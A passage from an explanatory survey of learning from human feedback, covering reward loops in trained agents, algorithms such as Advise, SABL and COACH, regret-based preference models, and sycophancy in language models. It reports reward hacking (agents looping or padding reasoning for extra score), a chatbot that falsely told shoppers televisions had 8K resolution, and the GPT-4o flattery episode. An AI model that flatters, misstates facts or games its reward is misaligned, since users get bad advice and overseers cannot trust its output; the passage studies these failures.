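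The labels may have mattered too. Pressing a key labeled only as negative feedback for a robot is easier than giving a dog an electric shock or a small boy a harsh scolding. Money seems a less likely explanation, because both teams told people they could earn more if the learner did well.

People can change their feedback when they have a reason to. Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of the feedback that each trainer gave for each action in each place, then gave it to simulated dogs. None of these dogs learned the task, so the trainers must have been changing their responses over time in a way that mattered for learning. Unlike the people in the garden, these trainers had a display of the dog's plan and a task that obviously required a change of direction.

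Trainers may also adjust their feedback in ways that reward buttons don't allow. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) describes 104 pairs of people who played a teaching game using written messages. Teachers at first mostly wrote descriptions that corrected specific behaviour, then moved towards praise and criticism as the learners' scores improved. An owner who could type "don't come back for more" might end a positive reward cycle at once.

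Knox and Stone's results also show that trainers can punish more without understanding incentives. Many of the trainers who turned negative still left a positive reward cycle, so they may have noticed that something was wrong without finding what to change. Comparing the reward for the same correct step at different discount factors in Knox and Stone's records would show whether the trainers had changed their standards. If they had not, the two sets of trainers behaved much more alike than the totals suggest.

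## Learning algorithms that treat feedback as a comment on behaviour

If people keep praising correct steps however a learner uses the praise, designers can change the learner instead. Several algorithms, like the action-signaling learners in the garden, treat "good" and "bad" as comments on what the agent has just done, and make that action more or less likely in response.

### Labels for the right action

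Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, built an algorithm called Advise for trainers who say "right" or "wrong" after some of an agent's actions. Advise assumes that the trainer knows the right action but that each label is correct only with probability C, because of slips and noise. For each action in each state, it subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones to get Δ. The probability that the action is right is then

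C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If C is 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98.5%. Further praise soon adds almost nothing because a probability can't exceed 100%. Praise for coming forward also never makes stepping back more attractive.

An Advise agent also learns from ordinary programmed reward, such as points in a game. It estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be best, then multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the labels. Suppose experience implies a 40% chance that going in is best and a 60% chance that stepping back is, while the labels imply 94% and 6%. The products are 0.376 and 0.036, so the agent has about a 91% chance of going in. It still plans ahead, but it adds up only the programmed reward.

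Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program standing in for the trainer. They compared it with agents that turned each label into extra reward, and some of these agents got stuck in loops when labels were rare or often wrong. In Frogger this happened whenever a label was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers reduced the value to 1. In Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost chased it away. Griffith and colleagues did not add up the rewards around these loops, but an agent in a positive reward cycle would behave the same way. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that other researchers later validated Advise with human trainers.

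### What silence means

Fido's loop depends on his owner's silence when he steps back. A reward-maximizing learner counts that silence as a reward of zero, while the Advise algorithm ignores it. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) developed SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. SABL can treat silence as evidence that the step was wrong.

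SABL's model of the trainer has three numbers: how often the trainer misjudges an action, and how often they stay silent after an action they think right or wrong. Suppose Fido's owner misjudges 10% of his actions, stays silent after 10% of those she thinks right, and stays silent after 90% of those she thinks wrong. The model then predicts these responses:

| Owner's response | After a right action | After a wrong action |
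|---|---|---|
| Praise | 81% | 9% |
| Punishment | 1% | 9% |
| Silence | 18% | 82% |

Silence is more than four times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. If Fido has three possible actions and at first thinks each equally likely to be right, one silence after stepping back lowers the estimated chance that stepping back is right from 33% to 10%.

The same silence from an owner who mostly punishes would suggest that the action was right, and SABL learns badly if it assumes the wrong kind of trainer. A second version, I-SABL, learns the trainer's habits during training. Where explicit feedback has already made the right action clear, it can check whether silence tends to follow right or wrong actions. It can then use this to interpret silence where the trainer has given little explicit feedback.

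In Loftin and colleagues' studies, people taught a virtual animal, robot or arrow to run towards objects that appeared at the edges of the screen. In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and usually stayed silent after wrong ones. In another 93, the trainer usually responded to both. In 86% of sessions with paid workers on Mechanical Turk, the trainer usually responded to both. The researchers had recruited some of the volunteers from online dog-training groups, including one about positive reinforcement, which may explain part of the difference. The learner's appearance mattered less than the researchers expected. Paid workers followed the reward-and-silence strategy in 14% of sessions with a dog and 10% with a robot.

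Loftin and colleagues found that their algorithms learned from less feedback than algorithms that treated it as numerical reward. However, these studies can't show whether SABL avoids loops in practice. The learner's action did not affect where the next object appeared, so the learner could not recreate a situation in which it had earned praise.

### The same step from three dogs

Advise and SABL both assume that a trainer's response depends on whether an action is right, not on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption before designing their own algorithm. Their participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The experimenters told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. Bad dogs walked straight across the green tiles, alright dogs took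 a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

Every dog made three scripted walks. On the first two, it behaved as its description suggested, and on the third, all the dogs took the detour. All participants therefore judged the same first step on the third walk, using the slider from −50 to 50.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback for the step | Median |
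|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Most people rewarded a step when the dog had been trampling the green tiles, but the same step drew punishment when the dog had done as well or better before. The difference in feedback between the bad dogs and each of the other groups was statistically significant, but the difference in feedback between the alright and good dogs was not.

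### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this result by modelling feedback as the advantage, Q − V, which compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour. Q and V measure success at the trainer's task, such as getting home quickly, not the amount of praise the dog collects.

Suppose that from the garden gate the flowerbed is worth 0 to Fido's owner, a detour is worth 5 and the direct path 8. The advantage of each choice depends on what Fido normally does:

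| Fido's usual choice | Feedback for the flowerbed | For the detour | For the direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerbed | 0 | +5 | +8 |
| Detour | −5 | 0 | +3 |
| Direct path | −8 | −3 | 0 |

The trainer praises the detour while it is an improvement and criticises it once Fido has learned to do better. The trainer also gives more praise for bigger improvements. Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback in both ways, and to praise a good action less as it becomes a habit.

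The advantage model predicts this fading because V is the average value of everything Fido might do, weighted by how often he does it. If he takes the direct path half the time and otherwise goes through the flowerbed, V is 4 and the path earns 8 − 4 = 4. This falls to 0.8 when he takes the path 90% of the time, because V is then 7.2, and to zero when he always takes it.

The dog experiment only partly fits this model. A dog that always takes the detour is behaving no better or worse than usual when it does so again, so the feedback should be zero, but people gave −18.3. They may have expected the dog to improve after two rounds of criticism, or they may have judged it partly against a fixed standard. The experiment is good evidence that a learner's past behaviour affects feedback, but much weaker evidence that people's feedback equals the advantage.

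### How COACH learns

The algorithm is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic program, the "actor" chooses actions and the "critic" estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. This estimate is an estimate of the advantage, and the actor uses it to adjust its policy. If a person's feedback already approximates the advantage, the person can replace the critic. After each action, COACH changes the policy by

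Δθ = α × ∇π(s, a) × f / π(s, a).

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, Δθ is the change in them, and the learning rate α sets the size of that change. The trainer's feedback is f, and π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, punishment moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from having a larger total effect on θ just because the agent takes them more often.

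MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges if the trainer's average feedback for each action equals that action's Q-value or advantage. The policy then improves at the trainer's task until no small change would help, although a very different policy might still be better. The trainer can also add any amount to the feedback in a state, as long as it is the same for every action there, because these additions cancel out on average. A trainer who is equally generous about every action therefore doesn't mislead COACH, but the same generosity can stop a far-sighted reward-maximizer from reaching its goal.

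A trainer would have to read the agent's policy directly to give exactly the right feedback, but people can only estimate the policy from the agent's behaviour. They may also give different kinds of feedback before they know the agent well, which is why *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* analyses COACH separately with reward, policy and advantage feedback.

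### Whether praise has to fade

If people did give the exact advantage, a positive reward cycle would stop producing reward once an agent adopted it. Suppose Fido always turns back at the door and then comes forward again. Both steps would be his usual behaviour, so each would receive zero, and only going in would receive praise.

Trainers' praise fades more slowly than the advantage of the actions they praise. In Ho and colleagues' garden experiment, people still rewarded early correct steps after the dog had made no mistakes for seven days, when the advantage of those steps would have been zero. Some of the fading may come from fatigue rather than the dog's progress, since MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that tired trainers would also give less feedback.

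MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations show that COACH doesn't need trainers to reduce their praise over time. The researchers used three simulated trainers to teach Q-learning, TAMER and COACH agents to cross a grid while avoiding a row of forbidden squares. The first trainer gave only the task's own rewards of +5 at the goal and −1 on forbidden squares. The second added +1 for every correct step and never reduced it. The third gave the exact advantage, recalculated as the agent's policy changed.

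| Feedback | Q-learning, γ = 0.99 | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Learned poorly |
| Constant praise for correct steps | Fell into positive reward cycles | Learned well | Learned well |
| Exact advantage | Struggled, and 14% of runs failed | 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

Constant praise traps Fido in a loop. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 50, ten times the reward for reaching the goal in this grid. COACH avoided this loop because it strengthened each correct step, including the step into the goal, when the trainer praised it, and gave a step back no credit for the praise that would follow. COACH can therefore avoid loops even if the advantage model is false.

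Fading praise also didn't make Q-learning reliable. When the reward is the exact advantage, an agent gains nothing by repeating an established loop. But the advantage changes whenever the policy does, and Q-learning is designed for a fixed reward, so feedback that was correct early in training can leave the agent with estimates that no longer apply.

### When praise covers earlier steps

In these simulations, COACH credited feedback only to the latest action, so it learned poorly from task rewards, which give no information about most steps on the way to the goal. COACH can also keep an *eligibility trace*, a record of recent actions that lets feedback affect those actions. The latest action gets full credit, the one before it gets a fraction λ, the one before that λ², and so on. With λ = 0.9, COACH learned a reasonable route from task rewards, though more slowly than Q-learning.

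A long trace could bring the loop back. If Fido steps back and his owner praises him for coming forward, the trace credits some of that praise to the step back. If he keeps looping, the step back receives

λ + λ³ + λ⁵ + …

This is the same sum that made looping attractive to a reward-maximizer, with λ in place of γ. If the trace ends at the door, going in gets a credit of 1, so the step back would get more credit when λ is above about 0.618. This follows from the arithmetic, but MacGlashan and colleagues reported no test that combined a long trace with constant praise. Their evidence that COACH avoids loops therefore covers only the version without a trace.

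### Training a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers acted as the trainer and gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH associated each signal with what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

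The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes: following a ball, keeping its distance from the ball, hiding from it, travelling back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and driving to the cylinder. To teach the last, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. This button had a very long trace (λ = 0.9999), so it strengthened the whole approach to the cylinder. The ordinary buttons used λ = 0.95, which at this speed halves the credit about every 0.45 seconds.

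TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up in stages, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case to show why. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it could see the ball and drive forward if it could see only the cylinder. They taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and then taught it to drive forward. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

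The single reward had made the robot unlearn the behaviour being rewarded. TAMER treats each piece of feedback as a sample of the reward it should predict. The rapid presses had produced a high prediction for staying, and one press was a low sample by comparison, so it lowered that prediction below the prediction for driving forward. A trainer who praises a familiar behaviour less could therefore weaken it by accident. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

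These trials show that COACH can work on a physical robot with noisy camera images. They provide little evidence about how ordinary people would manage, because the only trainer understood the algorithm and deliberately used the kinds of feedback it was built for.

### Learning from images

The TurtleBot relied on image features the researchers had designed by hand. Two later systems used neural networks to learn from screen images. In both, the researchers first trained part of the network without human feedback to compress images from the game, so that the network would have less to learn from the trainer's limited feedback.

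Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, tested such a system on the Atari game Bowling. Like TAMER, the system doesn't plan ahead, but it stores past feedback and learns from it repeatedly. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, typically giving feedback about 1,000 times. After seven minutes the agents' average score exceeded their trainers', and after 15 it exceeded an expert player's. The original TAMER, which could represent only simple relationships between images and feedback, failed to learn the game in the same time.

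*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH and compared it with Deep TAMER on two tasks in a Minecraft room, with two of the researchers as trainers. Both systems learned to reach a gold block consistently within a few attempts. The other task was to walk clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned this from fewer than 100 feedback signals, while Deep TAMER kept stopping and in some runs permanently lost what it had learned.

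Walking around the room is also a loop, but one the trainer wants. Arumugam and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward-maximizer given a positive reward at each corner would stay at one corner and collect that reward repeatedly. A Deep COACH agent doesn't try to accumulate reward, so it can learn to keep moving.

Deep COACH also uses traces to limit the problem. It splits the agent's experience into short stretches that end each time the trainer gives feedback, and credits each action only with the next signal, multiplied by λ = 0.35 for every step in between. Stepping back would receive only 0.35 of the next praise, while going in would receive all of it, however long Fido looped.

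Deep TAMER also got stuck in a loop of turning left and right, but this wasn't a positive reward cycle, because Deep TAMER doesn't accumulate reward. Arumugam and colleagues traced the loop to feedback for one turn also being applied to the opposite turn, because the agent couldn't tell exactly which action the trainer meant.

The trainers gave Deep COACH less feedback as it improved, which fits the advantage model. But the trainers were the researchers themselves, and the comparison had only five runs of one task and three of the other. Arumugam and colleagues left it to later work to test Deep COACH with trainers who didn't know the algorithm.

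### Feedback without a button

Researchers are looking for ways to get feedback without asking people to press anything. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded blood flow in the front of the brain while 25 people watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and a game character. When people were only watching, the agent began by performing well and sometimes switched to worse behaviour. The researchers trained programs to recognise from the brain recordings how well the agent was doing. The programs averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 67% when separating good from poor behaviour, and 46% with three levels of performance.

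The researchers have not yet used these signals to train an agent. A designer who did would still have to decide whether the agent should add them up, and involuntary approval could contribute to a positive reward cycle just as a button press can. The signal also lags by 5 to 7 seconds, so it would be harder to tell which action the person approved of.

### What the agent gives up

A reward-maximizer needs feedback only when it reaches the goal, and can work out which earlier steps led there. If the agent doesn't add up feedback over time, the trainer has to identify the useful steps by judging each one, as with TAMER. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that feedback about an agent's policy requires a trainer who knows a nearly optimal way to do the task. Short-sighted agents also tend to overfit, learning their training situations too closely to handle new ones well.

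Like Knox and Stone's short-sighted agents, an agent that learns only which steps the trainer likes may find no way around a blocked path. Similarly, if Fido's owner doesn't know about a shortcut through the side gate, and Fido treats her praise as a comment on each step, Fido will learn the route she knows rather than the shortcut.

The agent can still outperform its trainer. In the bowling experiment, six of the nine agents outscored the people who had trained them, and Warnell and colleagues see this as a promising way to build agents with superhuman skill. A person may recognise a well-aimed ball without being able to bowl one consistently, and the agent can repeat the good throws more reliably. But it relies on the trainer's judgement, so if the trainer praises a weak strategy, the agent has no other information to correct the mistake.

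Designers can supply such a source through a programmed reward, as in Advise, but someone then has to write a reward function that describes the task. For tasks with many steps, Loftin and colleagues propose that the learner use the trainer's comments to infer a reward function under which the trainer's preferred behaviour is best, and then plan to maximize it. If Fido inferred that his owner wanted him in the house, he could look for a new route when the path was blocked, and he would gain nothing by turning back at the door. But he could also infer the wrong goal, such as staying on the path, and then he might never go in.

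## Language-model raters who judge before the outcome is known

Standard language-model training gives each reply only one score, after the model has finished writing it, so the loop from Knox and Stone's grid world can't occur within a single reply. Repeating a paragraph helps only if it raises the score of the whole reply.

Language-model raters may resemble Fido's owner in judging before the outcome is known. She rewards a step because she expects it to lead into the house. A rater who reads advice about which laptop to buy also has to guess how well the advice will turn out, because nobody has bought the laptop yet. The rating is partly a forecast, but training uses it as if it measured the result, so the model can learn to raise the rater's forecast without improving the outcome.

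Ratings can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to timing. Raters may make errors because they are careless or inconsistent. They may also prefer replies that agree with them or praise them, which teaches a model to flatter, a behavior researchers call *sycophancy*. Neither problem is a positive reward cycle, and the remedies differ. Seeing the outcome may help a rater who forecasts badly, but it may not change a rater's taste for flattery.

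### Two accounts of what a preference expresses

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people who compare two clips of an agent tend to prefer the one in which it collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the clip's *partial return*. If the two clips have partial returns R₁ and R₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is

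1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)).

They propose that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The regret of one step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where the star means the agent follows the best policy from then on. The clip's regret is the sum of the regrets of its steps. The preference formula stays the same, except that negative regret replaces the partial return.

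Suppose each step Fido spends outside has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. In the first clip he takes two steps towards the door, and in the second he takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return account predicts even odds. But the second clip leaves him four steps further from the door than the first. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, so the regret account predicts a 98% chance that his owner prefers the first.

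If each action has a certain result, the regret of a whole clip is

V\*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V\*(end)].

The last term is a forecast of what the agent can still achieve after the clip ends. Someone who judges by regret therefore gives credit for good prospects, much as a trainer does with progress reward. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost nothing yet, so it has the higher partial return, but most people would probably prefer the second clip. The advantage in COACH compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour. Regret compares it with the best action, so a rater who judges by regret has no reason to change a judgement as the agent improves.

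To compare the two accounts, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most steps lost 1 or 2. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Under the regret account, people's actual choices had a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% under partial return and 50% for guessing. Even among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

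This is good evidence that people take prospects into account, though neither formula predicted individual choices well. The players could also see the whole map and knew what everything was worth. The regret account assumes that people recognise the best behaviour, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people who lack expertise are less able to do so.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people actually judge by regret, the supposed reward model learns the optimal advantage, Q\* − V\*, which is the negative of a step's regret. It is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other. In Fido's case, a step towards the door scores 0 and a step back scores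 −2.

If the model learns these numbers exactly, using them as rewards does no harm. Fido loses 2 on each trip back and forth and loses nothing by going in. No policy can earn more than 0 from any state, so the best policy is the same at every discount factor. Potential-based shaping produces the same scores when the potential of each state is its true value, V\*.

Comparisons, however, show only differences between scores. If the model adds the same amount to every step's score, the totals for two clips of equal length rise equally and the predicted preference doesn't change. Suppose all of Fido's scores are 1.5 too high. A step forward now earns 1.5 and a step back −0.5, so each round trip gains 1, and at γ = 1 he never goes in. The extra 1.5 comes from fitting the model, not from his owner being too generous. If the scores are too low instead, an agent may end its task when it should carry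 on.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using a program that gave preferences according to regret. They compared an agent that added up the learned scores over time with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step, as TAMER does. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. The researchers predicted that the agent that added up scores would avoid finishing if any loop had a positive total score, and would seek to finish if every loop had a negative one. This held in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both agents performed almost perfectly.

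True positive reward cycles arose in these runs without trainers who gave mostly praise. But the raters were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how often human comparisons would produce such cycles.

Designers can reduce the problem by letting some clips continue after the task has ended, with the agent staying in the end state and earning nothing. This gives the model a fixed zero to measure other steps against. In the grid worlds, it moved the scores of the best actions closer to zero, but not exactly to zero. Knox and colleagues warn that a learned reward can still push an agent towards or away from finishing for no good reason. They suggest that this risk may be partly why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often give every episode the same length.

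### One reply at a time

Knox and colleagues also use the regret account to reinterpret language-model training. In a conversation, each reply is an action and the user's next message helps to create a new state. Developers have usually trained the model to maximize the score of each reply separately. Between one reply and the next, this amounts to γ = 0. (The γ = 1 that Lambert describes applies to the tokens within a reply.)

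The developers' code is the same whether they interpret the score as a reward for one turn or as an optimal advantage. If it is a reward, ignoring all later turns is hard to justify, because an assistant should care how the whole conversation goes. An optimal advantage already includes the rater's view of where the reply will lead, so the best choice is the reply with the highest score, whatever the discount factor.

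This would explain how training can work well without planning ahead. It also means that language-model training relies on the rater's foresight, including any mistakes in it, just as TAMER relies on its trainer's.

The grid-world evidence for regret doesn't show that language-model raters judge by regret. If a task ends after one reply, regret and reward predict the same preference. The regret of each reply is V\* for the prompt minus the reward for the reply, and V\* is the same for both replies, so it cancels. Researchers therefore can't tell from comparisons of single replies whether a rater looked ahead, and have to check the ratings against what happens afterwards.

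### When the reply changes the forecast

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran such a check in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see every feature, but the shopper had to ask about them. Buying an unsuitable product had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. A suitable product's utility was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable one scored 1.

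A larger language model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings, making 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice task. In one version, it judged the chatbot straight after deciding what to buy. In the other, which the researchers call hindsight, it first found out whether the product met the requirement. The researchers trained chatbots on both kinds of feedback with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons.

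| Method and timing of feedback | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase can have negative utility, so at least 71% of the shoppers in the first row must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. On average, the shoppers in that row would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight correctly told the shopper that none did.

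An immediate rating depends on what the shopper believes after the conversation, and the chatbot can change those beliefs. In the hindsight version, a language model simulates the result of the purchase independently of what the chatbot said, so a false claim about the television can't improve the simulated result. So the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller model, average utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

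The researchers then had 200 people use two of the chatbots, both trained with DPO. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and buyers then learned whether their product was suitable. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
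| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate at which people regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although one gave much worse advice. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

This is strong evidence that training on early ratings can go badly wrong, though only for tasks like this one. The raters used for training were simulated, and the researchers had hidden the product features from them. A human rater with the product list could have caught the lie about the television immediately. The underlying problem was that the raters lacked information, and waiting for the outcome was one way to provide it. Each conversation received only one rating, so the chatbots didn't exploit a reward cycle. The raters erred because they judged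 sensibly from false information the chatbots gave them.

For advice with distant consequences, the rater may need to see a long way ahead. Liang and colleagues show that if a rater sees the results for N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two chatbots can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 1.1 times the range of possible rewards after 20 steps and about 0.05 times after 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 times the range after 50 steps. A rater who looks at the outcome once can tell whether a television has 8K resolution, but could miss most of the consequences of career advice.

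### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which ratings from real users probably contributed to a model's flattery. In April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

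OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

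The same kind of feedback also influenced the decision to release the model. Before the launch, OpenAI let a few users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In a subsequent statement, it said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

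The episode is evidence of flattery, but it doesn't establish how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and the update also changed the model's memory and training data. It is unclear whether later ratings would have prevented the problem. Someone who quits a job on the model's advice may come to regret it and lower the rating, but someone whom the model tells that a mediocre poem is brilliant may never find out otherwise.

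Raters' small preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard form of training, which ideally multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where r is the reply's score and β measures how strongly training optimises for the score.

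Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model agrees with it 30% of the time. If every reply that agrees scores 1 point more than every reply that corrects the user, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 54%, and training with β = 3 raises it to 90%. A model that never agreed before training would not start, because this form of training can only change how often the model gives replies it could already give.

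In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this preference predicted how the language model's behaviour would change. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. Their mechanism requires only one prompt, one reply and a biased score, so flattery can grow without a reward cycle. It can also grow when the facts are already known, because a rater can prefer agreement without misjudging the future.

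### Asking again later

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers rely too much on what users prefer in the moment and should give more weight to effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and independence. The term "alignment myopia" could confuse readers, because short-sighted agents avoided loops in the grid world. Those agents didn't need to consider the future because their trainers did. A short-sighted language model lacks that protection if its rater also considers only the present.

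In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues tried collecting later ratings from people using chatbots in daily life. They built BITE, a browser extension that looks for conversations about subjects such as shopping, travel and job applications. After such a conversation, BITE asks the user to rate six qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness. If the user later receives something like a booking confirmation, BITE asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

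Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected later ratings for 71 of them. Ratings of trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), mostly downward, which participants said was because they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options. This is only weak evidence that early ratings can be too favourable, since with six qualities to compare, one result just below 0.05 could easily be chance. People who later made a booking also may not have followed the chatbot's advice, and the researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

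Some changes between early and late ratings may reflect people's inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This is evidence of rater error, which would affect late ratings as well as early ones. A study of delayed ratings could account for this error by asking some people to rate a conversation again before they have learned anything new.

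### Telling raters what to judge

Developers can also change the instructions they give raters. They have to choose which qualities to ask about, how to word the question and whether to collect rankings or written comments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers make these choices very differently and often give only partial reasons for them, or none.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game again to test whether instructions could make people judge by partial return or by regret. When the screen displayed either quantity for each clip, people's preferences moved towards it. Showing these quantities wouldn't be possible in practice, because the software would already need to know the true rewards. Teaching people to work out either quantity themselves also changed their preferences,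 with ten people in each group.

The training worked less well when people had to apply it to a new game. People trained to judge by partial return still did so, but training in regret had no clear effect. The researchers suspect that both calculating regret and learning a new game was too tiring. People without this training already judged more by regret than by partial return, which left less room for improvement.

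Changing only the question had a smaller effect. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people significantly towards partial return. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" moved them slightly, but not significantly, towards regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers designed another question to make people consider where the van ended up, but it moved them towards judging the quality of its decisions. Each of these groups had only nine or ten people, so the exact effects of the wording are uncertain.

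Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for tasks with many steps, because the two accounts rarely differ when a rater judges a single reply. Better instructions might make a language-model rater reason more about where a reply will lead, but they can't supply missing facts, such as whether the recommended television has 8K resolution.

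## Step-by-step and turn-by-turn scores in language-model training

A single score at the end gives little guidance about a long piece of reasoning, so some developers score the parts of a reply separately and add up the results. This can bring back the incentive to loop.

A process reward model reads a solution one step at a time (a step is often one line of text) and gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1. Lightman and colleagues trained an influential early version for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using the judgements of people who had checked each step of solutions to mathematics problems. These people rewarded correct steps even when the solution's final answer was wrong.

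Human labels are expensive, so later teams automated them. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a second language model write eight completions from the end of each step. They labeled the step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. This test is lenient. If each completion has only a 20% chance of success, the step is labeled correct 83% of the time. The label also measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step helped. A step that merely repeats the question doesn't change the chance of success, so it can get the same label as a step that makes progress.

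### Why added scores reward padding

Suppose a model solves a problem in five steps and the process reward model scores each step 0.9, for a total of 4.5. If the model pads the solution with five restatements that also score 0.9, the total rises to 9.

A reward for the right answer doesn't remove the incentive to pad. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5, so the short correct solution would earn 9.5 and the padded one 14. A wrong answer stretched to 12 steps would earn 10.8, still more than the short correct solution.

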